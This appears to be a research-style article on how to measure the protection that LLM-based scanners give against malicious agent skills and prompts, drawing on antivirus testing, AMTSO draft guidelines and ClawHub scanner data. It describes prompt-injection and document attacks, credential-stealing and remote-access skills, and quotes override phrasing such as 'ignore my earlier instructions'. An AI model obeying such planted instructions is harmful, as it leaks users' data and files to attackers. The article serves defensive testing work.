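# Measuring how much protection LLM-based malicious instruction scanners provide

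## Malicious instruction scanners and how they are tested

A malicious instruction scanner is a tool that checks whether text or files meant for an AI system would make that system do harm. Many newer scanners use a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, for some or all of the judging. Scanner verdicts help determine whether a public catalogue offers a piece of software, whether a user sees a warning before installing it, and whether a prompt reaches a model.

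Vendors and researchers mostly publish how often a scanner flags the malicious instructions in a particular collection of samples. But a person deciding whether to rely on a scanner wants to know how much harm it would protect them from. Antivirus vendors and testing laboratories have worked for many years on the gap between detection rates and protection, so antivirus testing is the obvious place to look for lessons.

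### Agents, skills and registries

An AI agent is a program in which an LLM chooses and carries out actions on a computer. OpenClaw, for instance, runs on the user's own machine, where it can execute commands, change files and send network requests. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) warns that an attack on such an agent can reach essentially the whole system unless the user confines the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off environment.

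An agent skill is an installable folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a task. Anthropic brought skills to its coding agent in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. The worked example in Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) is a PDF skill that explains how to fill in forms and includes a Python script that extracts the form fields.

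The only file a skill must have is SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description. According to Agent Skills, the standard's website, an agent loads a skill in stages. At start-up, it reads only the name and description of each installed skill. When a task matches a description, it reads the full SKILL.md into its context, the text the model is working from. It then follows the instructions, opening other files or running bundled scripts as needed. The standard does not restrict the content or layout of the instructions, so a scanner has no fixed grammar to check them against.

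People publish and download skills through registries, which are public catalogues. An installed skill can typically do anything the user's own account can. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) released a snapshot of 67,453 skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, taken on 31 May 2026, with the registry's verdict on each. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 98,380 skills from two other registries in January 2026, about three months after the skill format appeared. Those two registries mainly index skills stored in public code repositories, and neither enforced any vetting.

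### How a malicious instruction reaches an agent

An LLM receives its developer's rules, the user's request and any document it is reading as text in the same context. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says LLMs inherently do not distinguish between instructions and data. If a web page contains an instruction, the model may carry it out.

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation distinguishes two kinds of attack. Prompt injection uses untrusted text in a model's context to make the model follow unintended instructions. A jailbreak is an instruction designed to override the model's built-in safety features. Microsoft instead classifies attacks by who carries them out. In a user prompt attack, the user tries to get around the system's rules. In a document attack, a third party hides instructions in an email, file or web page, and the user is usually the victim. One of Microsoft's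 examples is a document containing an instruction for the model to announce on the company blog that its security has been breached.

The security foundation OWASP put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks for LLM applications, for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that the number of recorded incidents nevertheless remains relatively low.

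Skills can also carry malicious instructions, which are harder for a scanner to detect there than in an email. Emails shouldn't give an agent instructions, so any instructions in one are suspicious. But a skill consists of instructions the agent is supposed to follow, so the scanner has to work out whether following them would harm the user.

A skill can do harm through its bundled scripts or through the wording of its SKILL.md file. Liu and colleagues call these code-level and instruction-level attacks. They show a skill that presents itself as a calculator while its code opens a connection that gives an attacker control of the user's machine. VirusTotal describes a finance skill that no antivirus engine flagged, because the package held almost no code and the danger lay in what its written instructions told people to do. Liu and colleagues ran the suspicious skills from their collection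 in isolated containers, reviewed the behaviour by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious.

### What each kind of scanner inspects

The simplest scanners search a skill's text and code for suspicious patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a remote script, a password left in a file, or an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. This is called static analysis because the scanner examines the files without running them. It is fast and gives the same result every time for the same input, but it can't always distinguish malicious code from legitimate code. Liu and colleagues point out that a script that reads environment variables (settings where programs often keep access keys) may be doing ordinary configuration or stealing credentials, and the matching line of code can look the same in both cases.

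Antivirus reputation services check whether a file is already known to be malicious. VirusTotal scans files with around seventy antivirus engines, checks web addresses against reputation lists, and reports how many engines flagged a problem. It can also look up a file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, without needing the file again. This works well for known malware bundled with a skill. According to Koc and colleagues, it misses the intent behind instructions to an agent, excessive authority, and behaviour that the publisher has not properly disclosed.

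An LLM can read a skill's prose as well as its code. In February 2026 VirusTotal extended its Code Insight feature to OpenClaw skills, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash model. The model starts with SKILL.md, then reads the scripts and resources that file refers to, and summarises what the skill does from a security perspective, regardless of what it claims to do. "VirusTotal" can therefore mean either a panel of antivirus engines or an LLM's opinion, and readers of a published result need to know which one produced it. Koc and colleagues use the name for the antivirus and reputation evidence.

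Other products combine methods. SkillSpector, from the chip maker NVIDIA, starts with static checks and can add an LLM stage that compares a skill's stated behavior with what its code appears to do. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* lists 68 vulnerability patterns in 17 categories. The project's own page, NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, describes how an earlier release turned findings into a score from 0 to 100. A critical finding added 50 points, a high-severity one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5, and executable scripts multiplied the result by 1.3. The recommendation was "safe" for scores up to 20, "caution" from 21 to 50, and "do not install" above 50. Two high-severity findings would therefore score 50 in a text-only skill, resulting in "caution", but 65 in a skill with scripts, resulting in "do not install". NVIDIA puts precision, the share of flagged items that are malicious,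 at about 87% with the LLM stage switched on, but the page names no test sample for the figure. It is also unclear whether "malicious" accurately describes what NVIDIA counted, since many of the patterns describe carelessness, such as dependencies without a fixed version.

Cisco's *Skill Scanner* is more modular still. Its basic scan runs three analyzers, which look for patterns in all files, check compiled Python code for tampering and trace how data moves through shell commands. The user can switch on others:

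- an analysis of data flow in Python files
- an LLM that reads SKILL.md and the scripts
- a VirusTotal lookup for binary files
- Cisco's own cloud service for text
- a further LLM step that tries to filter out false alarms

Cisco Skill Scanner can also run its LLM analysis several times and keep only the findings that appear in a majority of runs. Two sets of results reported for "Cisco Skill Scanner" may therefore come from quite different configurations. Cisco warns that a scan with no findings does not mean there is no risk.

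ClawHub's ClawScan system combines the outputs of several scanners with information about a skill's origin to produce one verdict. In the snapshot that Koc and colleagues studied, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of those verdicts. The scanners whose outputs it used (VirusTotal, static analysis and SkillSpector) rarely flagged the same skills, and none fully observed what an agent does when it executes a skill.

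Prompt classifiers do a related job, but they check text on its way into a model, often on every request, so they have to be quick. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions of 86 million and 22 million parameters, both tiny compared with current LLMs, and labels text "benign" or "malicious" with no explanation. It can process at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, or a few hundred English words. The median SKILL.md among the clean skills in Koc and colleagues' snapshot was 3,955 characters long, about twice that limit by the usual rule of thumb of four characters per token. Meta recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel. Microsoft's equivalent, Prompt Shields, can check both user input and the output of tools an agent calls, and developers have to choose which of these to cover.

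### What happens after a flag

A flag is any scanner output that marks an item as suspicious or malicious. What follows depends on whoever runs the scanner.

Under the partnership with VirusTotal that OpenClaw announced in February 2026, ClawHub automatically published skills that Code Insight judged benign, kept suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily in case a clean one had become malicious.

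The scheme has since become finer-grained. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists the results Pass, Review, Warn and Malicious, and only Malicious comes with an unconditional instruction not to install the skill. A separate risk level records how much power the skill would have if used as intended. A skill that publishes posts on the user's behalf may get "Review" and "Medium" simply because it acts through the user's account. An earlier version of the document, ClawHub's *Security Audits*, listed VirusTotal as one of three parts of the audit page. The current version instead lists SkillSpector, ClawScan's risk analysis and A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. A.I.G supplies evidence but cannot block a skill by itself.

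After severe findings, ClawHub can also hide a listing, or the publisher's future releases, until someone reviews the case. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains that moderators can lift the hold once they confirm a false positive, and that the publisher of a blocked version can download the scan results, fix the problem and upload a new version. An honest publisher therefore loses time and visibility after a false alarm, even if a person later corrects it.

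Outside registries, developers decide what happens when a scanner flags something. Cisco's tool can stop a software build when it finds something at or above a chosen severity. NVIDIA recommends blocking a release over any critical or high-severity finding until someone fixes it or formally accepts it. Microsoft lets developers set Prompt Shields to "block" or "annotate", and the service reports separately whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered the text. In "annotate" mode, an attack can count as detected and still reach the model.

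### The four outcomes of a test

To test a scanner, a tester needs a collection of items, each with a reference label that records a judgement of whether the item is malicious or harmless. The tester compares the scanner's verdicts with these labels, which sorts the items into four groups. The counts below are invented, for a scanner run on 100 malicious and 900 harmless skills.

| Reference label | Scanner flags it | Scanner does not flag it |
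|---|---|---|
| Malicious (100) | 80 detected (true positives) | 20 missed (false negatives) |
| Harmless (900) | 45 false alarms (false positives) | 855 correctly passed (true negatives) |

The detection rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of malicious items that the scanner flags. If it flags 80 of 100 malicious items, its detection rate is 80%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it flags. If it flags 45 of 900 harmless items, its false alarm rate is 5%.

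Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The scanner raised 125 flags and 80 were correct, so its precision is 80 / 125, or 64%. More than a third of its flags are wrong, even though it flags only one in twenty harmless skills. Precision changes with the base rate, the share of all scanned items that are malicious, which this example sets at 10%.

F1 combines precision and the detection rate into one number, their harmonic mean:

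F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Here F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, is 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a scanner cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything in a collection that is mostly harmless. F1 treats precision and detection as equally important, which may not suit a registry that considers missing one credential thief far worse than annoying a few publishers with false alarms.

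Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of each class's F1 score. This scanner's F1 is about 0.71 for the malicious class and about 0.96 for the harmless class, so its macro-F1 is about 0.84. A paper can therefore report either 0.71 or 0.84 for the same run.

All of these numbers also depend on what the tester counts as a flag. With SkillSpector's score, for example, a tester could count everything from "caution" upwards or only "do not install". The looser rule can raise the detection and false alarm rates but cannot lower either. Koc and colleagues counted a skill as flagged when the scanner rated it suspicious or malicious. A tester interested only in blocked downloads would set a higher threshold.

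### How laboratories test antivirus products

Independent laboratories have tested antivirus software for decades. AV-TEST, AV-Comparatives and SE Labs are among the best known. They compare products from many vendors and publish the results. Buyers consult these results, and vendors quote favorable ones.

In a typical test, the laboratory gathers recent malicious files or web addresses and installs each product on identically prepared machines. It exposes every machine to the same threats and records which threats each product stopped. It also runs harmless software past each product to count false alarms. In some tests, the products only scan files. Other tests let the attack proceed, so a product that misses the file can still stop the program once it starts doing something harmful.

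Vendors and testers have often disagreed about whether particular tests were fair. They try to settle these disputes through the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a non-profit founded in 2008 whose board is drawn from testing laboratories and vendors. Its Standard governs how laboratories conduct and disclose tests. A laboratory first writes a test plan with its methods and dates, then formally notifies every vendor whose product it will test. AMTSO publishes the notification, usually with the plan, and vendors can object to the design before the test begins. They also commit to cooperating and not interfering during the test. Afterwards, vendors comment again, and AMTSO reviews their feedback and the test data and publishes whether the test met the Standard. AMTSO does not endorse specific tests, so compliance means only that a test followed an open procedure, and people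 may still dispute its samples and scoring.

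## Detection compared with prevented harm

A scanner detects an attack by flagging it, but it protects someone only when it prevents harm that would otherwise have happened. To show protection, a tester therefore has to know that the attack would have worked and that the scanner stopped it.

A malicious skill might tell an agent to send the user's passwords to a web server. If the attacker's server went offline last month, flagging the skill is still correct but prevents no theft. If the scanner only writes its finding to a log that nobody reads, the detection doesn't stop the agent from sending the passwords. And if the scanner misses the instruction but another part of the same product blocks the transfer, the user is still safe.

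### How antivirus testing moved beyond scanning files

Large antivirus tests used to consist mostly of file scans, which measure only detection. The scans were easy to automate, and eWEEK's *The Anti-Malware Industry Tries to Save Itself* describes a test that compared 24 products on over a million samples. When AMTSO published its first papers, eWEEK pointed out that most high-volume tests copied files onto the test machine from network drives, which is not how people use their computers.

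Meanwhile, vendors were adding defences that only work once a program is running, and a file scan gives a product no credit for these. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016), a document that AMTSO first adopted in 2008, therefore recommended running the malware. It listed several things a tester could then measure:

- whether the product reported anything
- whether it removed everything the malware had changed
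- whether the malware was still active or would survive a restart
- whether the malware did any damage

Measuring detection and measuring prevented harm can produce different results for the same attack. A program that steals passwords may send them off before the product blocks and removes it. The product then does well on every measure except damage. AMTSO admitted that damage is often difficult to measure.

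AMTSO's *Whole-Product Testing Guidelines* (2016), which date from 2010, come close to the definition of protection above. The tester installs the complete product, usually with default settings, introduces each threat the way it would normally arrive, and judges the product by comparing the threat's impact on the system with and without the product. AMTSO preferred this to testing each component separately and adding up the results, because components often work together and one component can stop part of a threat while the rest gets through. It also advised testers to check the machine themselves, since a product's logs can be incomplete or wrong.

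AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) gives both kinds of result for the same products. It took over from an older test that measured only detection. In March 2026 the laboratory had 20 consumer products scan 10,000 malicious files, then ran any file that a product's scans had missed. If the product did not prevent or reverse all of the malware's changes within a set time, it failed that case. These are five of the results:

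| Product | Detected by online scan | Protection rate | Machines compromised, out of 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malwarebytes | 98.3% | 99.59% | 41 |
| Microsoft | 98.1% | 99.93% | 7 |
| ESET | 96.7% | 99.93% | 7 |
| Trend Micro | 93.4% | 99.09% | 91 |
| Panda | 88.2% | 99.17% | 83 |

Panda's online scan missed about 1,180 files, but only 83 of the 10,000 compromised the machine. Trend Micro's scan detected considerably more, yet its users would have been slightly worse off. Malwarebytes detected more than ESET and let through almost six times as many attacks. A buyer who chose by detection rate would have got several of these comparisons backwards. (Panda also raised 54 false alarms, the most of any product, so its users paid for some of that protection.)

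Other laboratories also run the malware. AV-TEST runs every file that a product's scan missed. AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test* (2026) records whether each product blocked a threat during the download or only after it started running.

Using VirusTotal's antivirus panel as a benchmark has the same problem. According to AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test*, such services usually run static command-line scanners, often without a connection to the vendor's cloud service. The vendor's full product may still stop a file that its engine misses there.

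A skill scanner's protection rate is probably lower than its detection rate, whereas Panda's was much higher. An antivirus product gets further chances to stop a file that its scan missed. A scanner that only checks a skill at installation gets none, so it can prevent only the attacks it flags, and it prevents fewer if people ignore some of its flags. Its protection rate therefore can't exceed its detection rate on working attacks.

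### AMTSO's draft rules for agent security products

AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) apply the whole-product approach to AI agents. The rules below come from draft version 0.1, dated 18 June 2026. Staff from security vendors (including Gen Digital and F-Secure) and testing laboratories (including AV-TEST and AVLab) wrote the draft. AMTSO (2026) announced it the next day, said the working group had developed the guidelines "at speed", and invited public comments until 20 July. AMTSO adopted and published the guidelines on 2 September 2026, according to its *Documents* page, and the adopted text may differ from the draft.

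AMTSO's draft covers cloud, browser and in-agent products that claim to protect agents. It counts skills among an agent's tools and lists malicious tools and skills as one of five routes of attack, so a skill scanner sold as protection for agents is in scope. The draft focuses on scenarios where the tester can observe the agent's whole chain of actions. It excludes tests that measure only the model's own resistance to jailbreaks.

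The most important rule in AMTSO's guidance is that a test case should normally count only if the malicious outcome can occur in a baseline run, which repeats the same attack scenario with the scanner switched off. If the attack fails even without the scanner, AMTSO says the tester should not record a missed detection, though the case may still be useful as a harmless control. The tester should also try ordinary tasks with the scanner off, so that the scanner isn't blamed for a task that never worked.

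Antivirus laboratories already do something similar. AVLab (2026) first runs its samples in Windows and monitors processes, network traffic and system changes to confirm that each one is malicious. AVLab's *Recent Results in March 2026* (2026) includes a column that counts the malicious changes made to a system with no antivirus installed.

An attack that once worked can also stop working. The server meant to receive the stolen data may have disappeared, a tool may no longer register with the agent, or a model update may have removed the vulnerability. The draft excludes such inactive scenarios unless the tester can safely imitate the missing part, for instance by running a substitute for the attacker's server. Where feasible, AMTSO wants a baseline both before and after the protected run, since something may change in between.

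A product can get credit for prevention by stopping the attack at any step before the harm occurs. Suppose an agent reads an email containing a hidden instruction, plans to obey it and tries to upload a confidential file. Blocking the upload counts as prevention even if the product missed the email, because the user was still protected. An alert raised only after the file has been uploaded does not count.

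AV-Comparatives uses a narrower test in its *Anti-Phishing Test Methodology*. It expects products to block a phishing page before the user enters anything, and it excludes tools that only inspect outgoing data. This is reasonable for testing how well products recognise phishing pages, but the same rule applied to agents would exclude any product that works by blocking the upload of stolen data, however many thefts it prevented.

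The draft sorts the results into six outcomes:

| Outcome | What happened in the run | What the scanner gets credit for |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | The product stopped or materially disrupted the malicious outcome | Prevention |
| Detected but not prevented | The product identified the attack, but the harmful action still went through | Detection only |
| Model refusal | The model declined, and nothing shows that the product caused this | Nothing |
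| Model recognition | The model remarked that something looked suspicious, but the harmful action went ahead and the product did nothing | Nothing |
| Missed | The harmful action went through with no relevant detection or prevention | Nothing |
| Inconclusive | The tester cannot determine what happened, for example because the evidence conflicts | Nothing established |

AMTSO prefers evidence the tester can observe to a vendor's account of what its product did. If the tester plants fake passwords and they turn up on the tester's server, the theft succeeded, whatever the product's dashboard shows.

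The baseline rule already removes attacks that the model refuses, but model refusals still need their own category because a model may respond differently from one run to the next. It may carry out an instruction in the baseline run and refuse it later, with the scanner on. Without a separate category, the tester would credit the scanner for the model's refusal.

### An invented tally of 100 scenarios

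In a made-up example, a vendor runs 100 attack scenarios against an agent with the vendor's scanner on, and the scanner flags 86 of them. The vendor could advertise an 86% detection rate. A tester then repeats all 100 scenarios with the scanner off.

| Result with the scanner off | Scenarios | Flagged with the scanner on |
|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeded | 60 | 48 |
| The model refused | 25 | 24 |
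| The attack was inactive | 15 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 86 |

Only the 60 attacks that succeeded in the baseline run count towards prevented harm. The scanner flagged 48 of them, or 80%, compared with 86% of all 100 scenarios. The overall rate is higher because the scanner also flagged 38 of the 40 scenarios that could not have harmed anyone. A real test could easily show the same pattern, since a crude malicious instruction may be easy for both the model and the scanner to recognise.

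The tester next checks what happened in those 60 scenarios when the scanner was on:

| Outcome with the scanner on | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Prevented | 36 |
| Detected but not prevented | 12 |
| Model refusal | 3 |
| Model recognition | 0 |
| Missed | 8 |
| Inconclusive | 1 |

The prevention rate is the number of attacks the scanner prevented divided by the number that succeeded in the baseline run:

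Prevention rate = 36 / 60 = 60%

The scanner that detected 86% of attacks therefore prevented 60% of those that worked. The draft does not specify a formula, and a tester could reasonably exclude the three refusals and the inconclusive case from the denominator, which would give 36 / 56, or 64%. Readers need to know which denominator the tester used.

Comparing only the two runs would slightly overstate the scanner's protection. With the scanner off, 60 attacks succeeded. With it on, 20 of them definitely succeeded and at least 39 failed, but the model stopped three of those that failed without the scanner's help. When a tester keeps only attacks that succeeded once, a few will have succeeded by luck and will fail on a second attempt with or without a scanner. Running a second baseline afterwards, again with the scanner off, helps to show how many.

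Removing dead and refused scenarios can raise a score as well as lower it. If the scanner had flagged only 10 of the 40 harmless scenarios, its raw detection rate would have been 58%, and the baseline rule would have raised it to 80%.

Even the 60% is only a rough measure of prevented harm, because it counts every attack equally. A scanner could stop 36 nuisance attacks and miss eight thefts of bank details. AMTSO asks testers to grade the severity of each scenario but leaves severity weighting to later versions.

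### Warnings that people can ignore

Many scanners only warn the user, who then decides whether to proceed. The draft allows approval prompts to count as prevention when they stop the attack. If the user clicks through and the attack succeeds, the scanner has only detected it. The same warning can therefore count as either prevention or detection, depending on how the tester simulates the user.

AMTSO's whole-product guidelines list eight ways for a tester to respond to a product's prompts, ranging from blocking everything, through pressing Enter each time, to allowing everything. The tester has to use the same one for every product. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology* uses the pessimistic option, which is to always click "Allow". If the product still protects the machine, the case counts as blocked. If the machine is compromised, AV-Comparatives calls the result "user-dependent",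 which earns half a point in its Malware Protection Test.

The amount of credit given for warnings can change a scanner's score a lot. Suppose the 12 attacks in the example that the scanner detected but did not prevent were all warnings that the tester clicked through. The scanner scores 60% with no credit for them, 70% with half credit, and 80% with full credit, which assumes that every user obeys every warning. Half credit is a convention, and it is accurate only if about half of users heed the warning. To estimate the protection from a registry's warning label, a tester would need to know how many people install the skill anyway.

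AMTSO asks testers to report automatic blocks separately from user approvals, and to describe whether a prompt gives a reasonable user enough information to make an informed decision. A prompt that names the file the agent is about to send and its destination might meet that standard, but "This skill may be risky" would not seem to.

### Advisories that block nothing

Under the draft, an advisory that only records a finding counts as detection if the harmful action still goes through. Microsoft's Prompt Shields in "annotate" mode is an example. Similarly, AV-Comparatives' real-world test does not count a firewall alert as protection if it asks whether to block traffic from malware that is already running.

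But an advisory may feed into a system that does block, as with the scanners that contribute to ClawHub's verdicts. In such cases it makes sense to test the whole system and attribute the protection to it. Testing one scanner can show how often it was right, but the protection also depends on what the registry does with the scanner's output.

An attacker may begin by asking an agent which tools and data it can reach, which looks much like ordinary troubleshooting. AMTSO's draft says testers should be cautious about scoring this stage, since only logging such requests may be a sensible strategy if the product prevents the harmful action later.

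### Skills that change after a scan

A scan at installation can be accurate and still leave the user unprotected. The publisher may add a malicious instruction in an update, or the skill may direct the agent to a web page whose contents later change. The draft lists these delayed changes among the attacks on tools and skills, along with tools that expand their capabilities once people trust them.

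A tester who scores the original verdict would mark the scanner correct, because the files were harmless when it scanned them, while one who scores the outcome would record a miss. Outcome scoring matches what the user cares about, but it may seem harsh when the vendor promised only a check before installation. AMTSO says results should reflect the scope of the product's claim. That is fair to the vendor, as long as nobody presents a good result as evidence of protection while the skill is in use.

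Repeated scanning narrows the gap, though even ClawHub's daily rescans could leave up to a day between a malicious change and the next scan. A new verdict in the registry protects someone who has already installed the skill only if it leads to the installed copy being disabled. A product that watches the agent's actions can still block the theft itself, regardless of when the instruction appeared.

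Such a product may detect the change by comparing the new version of a tool with the earlier one. If the tester wipes the product's memory between the two phases, it can't make that comparison. The draft says the report should then state that the test did not cover this ability. AMTSO's 2010 guidelines had already recommended tracking detection over the whole life of an attack, because products can gain and lose detections over time.

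### Attacks the model would have refused

Scanner vendors have most reason to dislike the rule that a scanner gets no credit for flagging an attack the model would have refused anyway. They could argue, with some justification, that the scanner flagged the attack correctly and that, because models sometimes fail to refuse, a second layer of defence is useful even when the first one holds.

The baseline is meant to measure what the scanner adds. If the model would have refused the attack every time, the scanner adds nothing for users of that model in that scenario. If the model refuses nine times out of ten, the scanner can help in the tenth case, and repeated baseline runs would reveal this. The draft also permits a test explicitly designed to measure how a product behaves when the model refuses, so a vendor can demonstrate the scanner as a second layer of protection as long as the report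 labels it as one.

The protection a scanner provides therefore depends on the model. In the invented tally, 25 attacks were excluded because the model refused them. A weaker model might have carried out all 25, and the scanner's prevention rate could then have been much higher, since it flagged 24 of them. A registry's users run many different models, so no single baseline can describe how much its scanner protects them all. AMTSO acknowledges that results may not transfer between models, or even between releases of one model.

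### The cost of running whole attacks

The main objection to measuring prevented harm is practical. Scanning a folder of skills is quick, whereas running each attack requires a working agent, realistic accounts and files, and somewhere safe to send the stolen data. AMTSO conceded in 2008 that tests which run malware are more complex than file scans and inherently difficult to reproduce. Vendors update their products between runs, and malware may depend on outside servers that change or disappear. Agents make results even harder to reproduce because the model's output varies and memory of earlier conversations can affect later runs.

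Tests of prevented harm tend to use fewer cases than tests of detection. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) used 200 test cases over two months, while the laboratory's March file-based test used 10,000 files. Small tests can reveal only large differences between products. The worst product in the file-based test failed in 0.91% of cases. At that rate, a product would be expected to fail fewer than two of 200 cases, which is hard to distinguish from failing none. The invented scanner's 60%, based on 60 valid scenarios, has a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 percentage points.

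AMTSO's reply to the problem of repeatability is fairly convincing. It says testers should reset the agent and its surroundings between independent scenarios, and host the malicious servers themselves so that the servers stay available. Where the model's variability affects the result, testers should repeat the run and report the spread of outcomes instead of a single pass or fail. They should also keep detailed logs and recordings so that others can check what happened even if they can't reproduce it. AMTSO gave similar advice in 2008, when it told testers to collect enough evidence to verify each run and to repeat tests over time with different samples.

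The draft offers less guidance on limiting the amount of testing, which repetition increases. Running 100 scenarios, each with a baseline run before and after, takes 300 runs, and doing each five times takes 1,500. The draft says that compromises will often be necessary and that testers should disclose any that might affect how people interpret the results. It recommends combining full attacks with tests of individual stages, which take fewer resources, as long as testers state which kind of test produced each result. It also limits tests of one agent compromising another to simple two-agent cases. *The times, they are a-changing* (Liles, 2026), an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, proposes continuous independent testing but leaves the cost of sustaining it to further research.

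Antivirus laboratories reduce their testing work by running only the files that a product's scan missed. This shortcut would also work for a skill scanner that automatically blocks everything it flags, because a blocked skill never reaches the agent. If the scanner only warns, the tester would still have to find out what happens after the warning.

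## Deciding which skills and prompts count as malicious

Running a skill shows what it does, but not whether it is malicious. A skill that copies a user's files to a remote server might be backing them up or stealing them, and the network traffic could look the same either way. Someone has to decide which it is before a tester can count a scanner's flag as a detection or a false alarm.

Deciding whether a skill or prompt is malicious is often hard, and two datasets may label the same skill differently. These decisions also have a large effect on scanners' scores. In ClawHub's data, moving one boundary between categories changes VirusTotal's detection rate from 73% to 13%, and SkillSpector's from 7% to 75%.

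### Malicious skills and other worrying skills

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later version of *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, sets two conditions for calling a skill malicious. First, the skill has to do at least one of six things: steal credentials, send out sensitive data, download and run outside code, abuse its privileges, manipulate the agent, or hide functions that its description doesn't reveal. Second, the way its author built it has to point to deliberate abuse rather than an accidental bug.

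The second condition does most of the work, because plenty of honest skills download code or read access keys. Several kinds of skill can set off a scanner without meeting it:

- A vulnerable skill contains a mistake that someone else could exploit, such as a password left in a file.
- An over-privileged skill asks for more access than its task requires.
- An unwanted skill does what it claims to do, but many users or registries would rather not have it.
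- A merely powerful skill needs sensitive access to do its job, and says so.

Koc and colleagues published some hard cases from ClawHub. One skill copies the user's meeting notes into local files, using the login session of a desktop app the user already has. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, while ClawHub's verdict was clean. Koc and colleagues think both results are right, because the skill discloses what it does and the score measures how much the user is trusting it with. A skill that handles biometric health data got the same two results.

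A controller for Roku streaming devices, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, was rated suspicious. It does control Rokus, but it also accepts commands through the messaging app Telegram and through a local channel on the user's machine, without properly disclosing either or clearly limiting who can use them. Koc and colleagues attribute the verdict to poor disclosure, not malice, so "vulnerable" would describe the controller better than "malicious".

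ClawHub labeled a browser automation skill malicious because it openly promotes getting past CAPTCHAs and bot detection. The person who installs the skill may be happy with it, and the websites it visits are more likely to be harmed. Koc and colleagues compare it to what antivirus vendors call potentially unwanted applications, which Microsoft classifies separately from malware. A registry can reasonably refuse to distribute such a tool. But if a tester uses the registry's verdict as the reference label, they will count a missed detection against a scanner that looks only for threats to the user and correctly finds none.

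Prompts raise the same problem. A user who types "ignore my earlier instructions" may have changed their mind, but the same words in an incoming email are probably an attack. One of the ClawHub skills contained similar wording and had a VirusTotal detection, yet it received only a "suspicious" verdict, pending human review.

Even a warning with an alarming name may be little help in telling suspicious skills from clean ones. SkillSpector raised its data exfiltration warning on 2.9% of the skills that ClawHub judged clean and 3.9% of those it judged suspicious. A skill can send data out because the user wants it to, as when an email summariser sends its summaries to a channel the user has chosen.

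### Where to put the suspicious skills

ClawHub has three verdicts, but a detection rate needs a yes-or-no label. In the snapshot of 31 May 2026, 61.9% of the 67,453 skills were clean, 37.8% were suspicious and 0.3%, or 206 skills, were malicious. A tester could count only the 206 as malicious or could add the 25,504 suspicious ones. The choice moves SkillSpector from last place to first:

| Scanner | Share flagged, counting only malicious verdicts | Share flagged, counting malicious and suspicious verdicts |
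|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 72.8% | 13.1% |
| Static analysis | 12.6% | 12.0% |
| SkillSpector | 6.8% | 74.8% |

The right-hand column is almost entirely about suspicious skills, and SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of them. Koc and colleagues say that "suspicious" on ClawHub means someone should review the skill before trusting it, and doesn't imply abuse. So the left-hand column is closer to what most people would mean by detecting malicious skills, while the right-hand column is closer to picking out skills that deserve a second look. Scanners are useful for both, but a vendor who reports only one number should say which of the two it measures.

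### How often ClawHub's scanners agree

Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for SkillSpector's maker NVIDIA, measured how often the ClawHub registry's three scanners flagged the same skills. They did not try to estimate how many skills are malicious. Together, the scanners flagged 35,600 skills, a little over half of the registry. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and 468, or 0.69% of the registry, were flagged by all three.

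Much of the apparent disagreement behind the 81.9% figure comes from SkillSpector, which flags skills far more readily than the other scanners. It flagged 48.7% of all skills, compared with 7.7% for VirusTotal and 6.6% for static analysis, and it accounts for 26,527 of the 29,153 skills that only one scanner flagged.

Simple percentages of agreement can mislead in the other direction. VirusTotal and static analysis gave the same answer on 87.4% of skills, which sounds impressive. But each of them cleared more than 90% of skills, so they would have agreed on about 86.7% even if they had handed out their flags at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds chance:

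kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For VirusTotal and static analysis, kappa is (0.8742 − 0.8670) / (1 − 0.8670), or about 0.054. The highest kappa for any pair of ClawHub's scanners was 0.082.

Kappa can't get near 1 when one scanner flags many more items than the other. The last column below gives the highest kappa each pair could have reached if the scanner with fewer flags had flagged only skills that the other one also flagged.

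| Pair of scanners | Skills both flagged | Share of all skills either flagged | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 6.5% | 0.054 | 0.91 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 9.4% | 0.045 | 0.16 |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 10.4% | 0.082 | 0.14 |

SkillSpector's kappas are low partly because it has a low threshold for flagging a skill. Its kappa with static analysis is more than half the maximum possible given how many skills each flagged. VirusTotal and static analysis flagged similar numbers of skills, so their kappa could have reached 0.91. Their low kappa therefore shows that they flag different skills.

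### Silver labels and circular scoring

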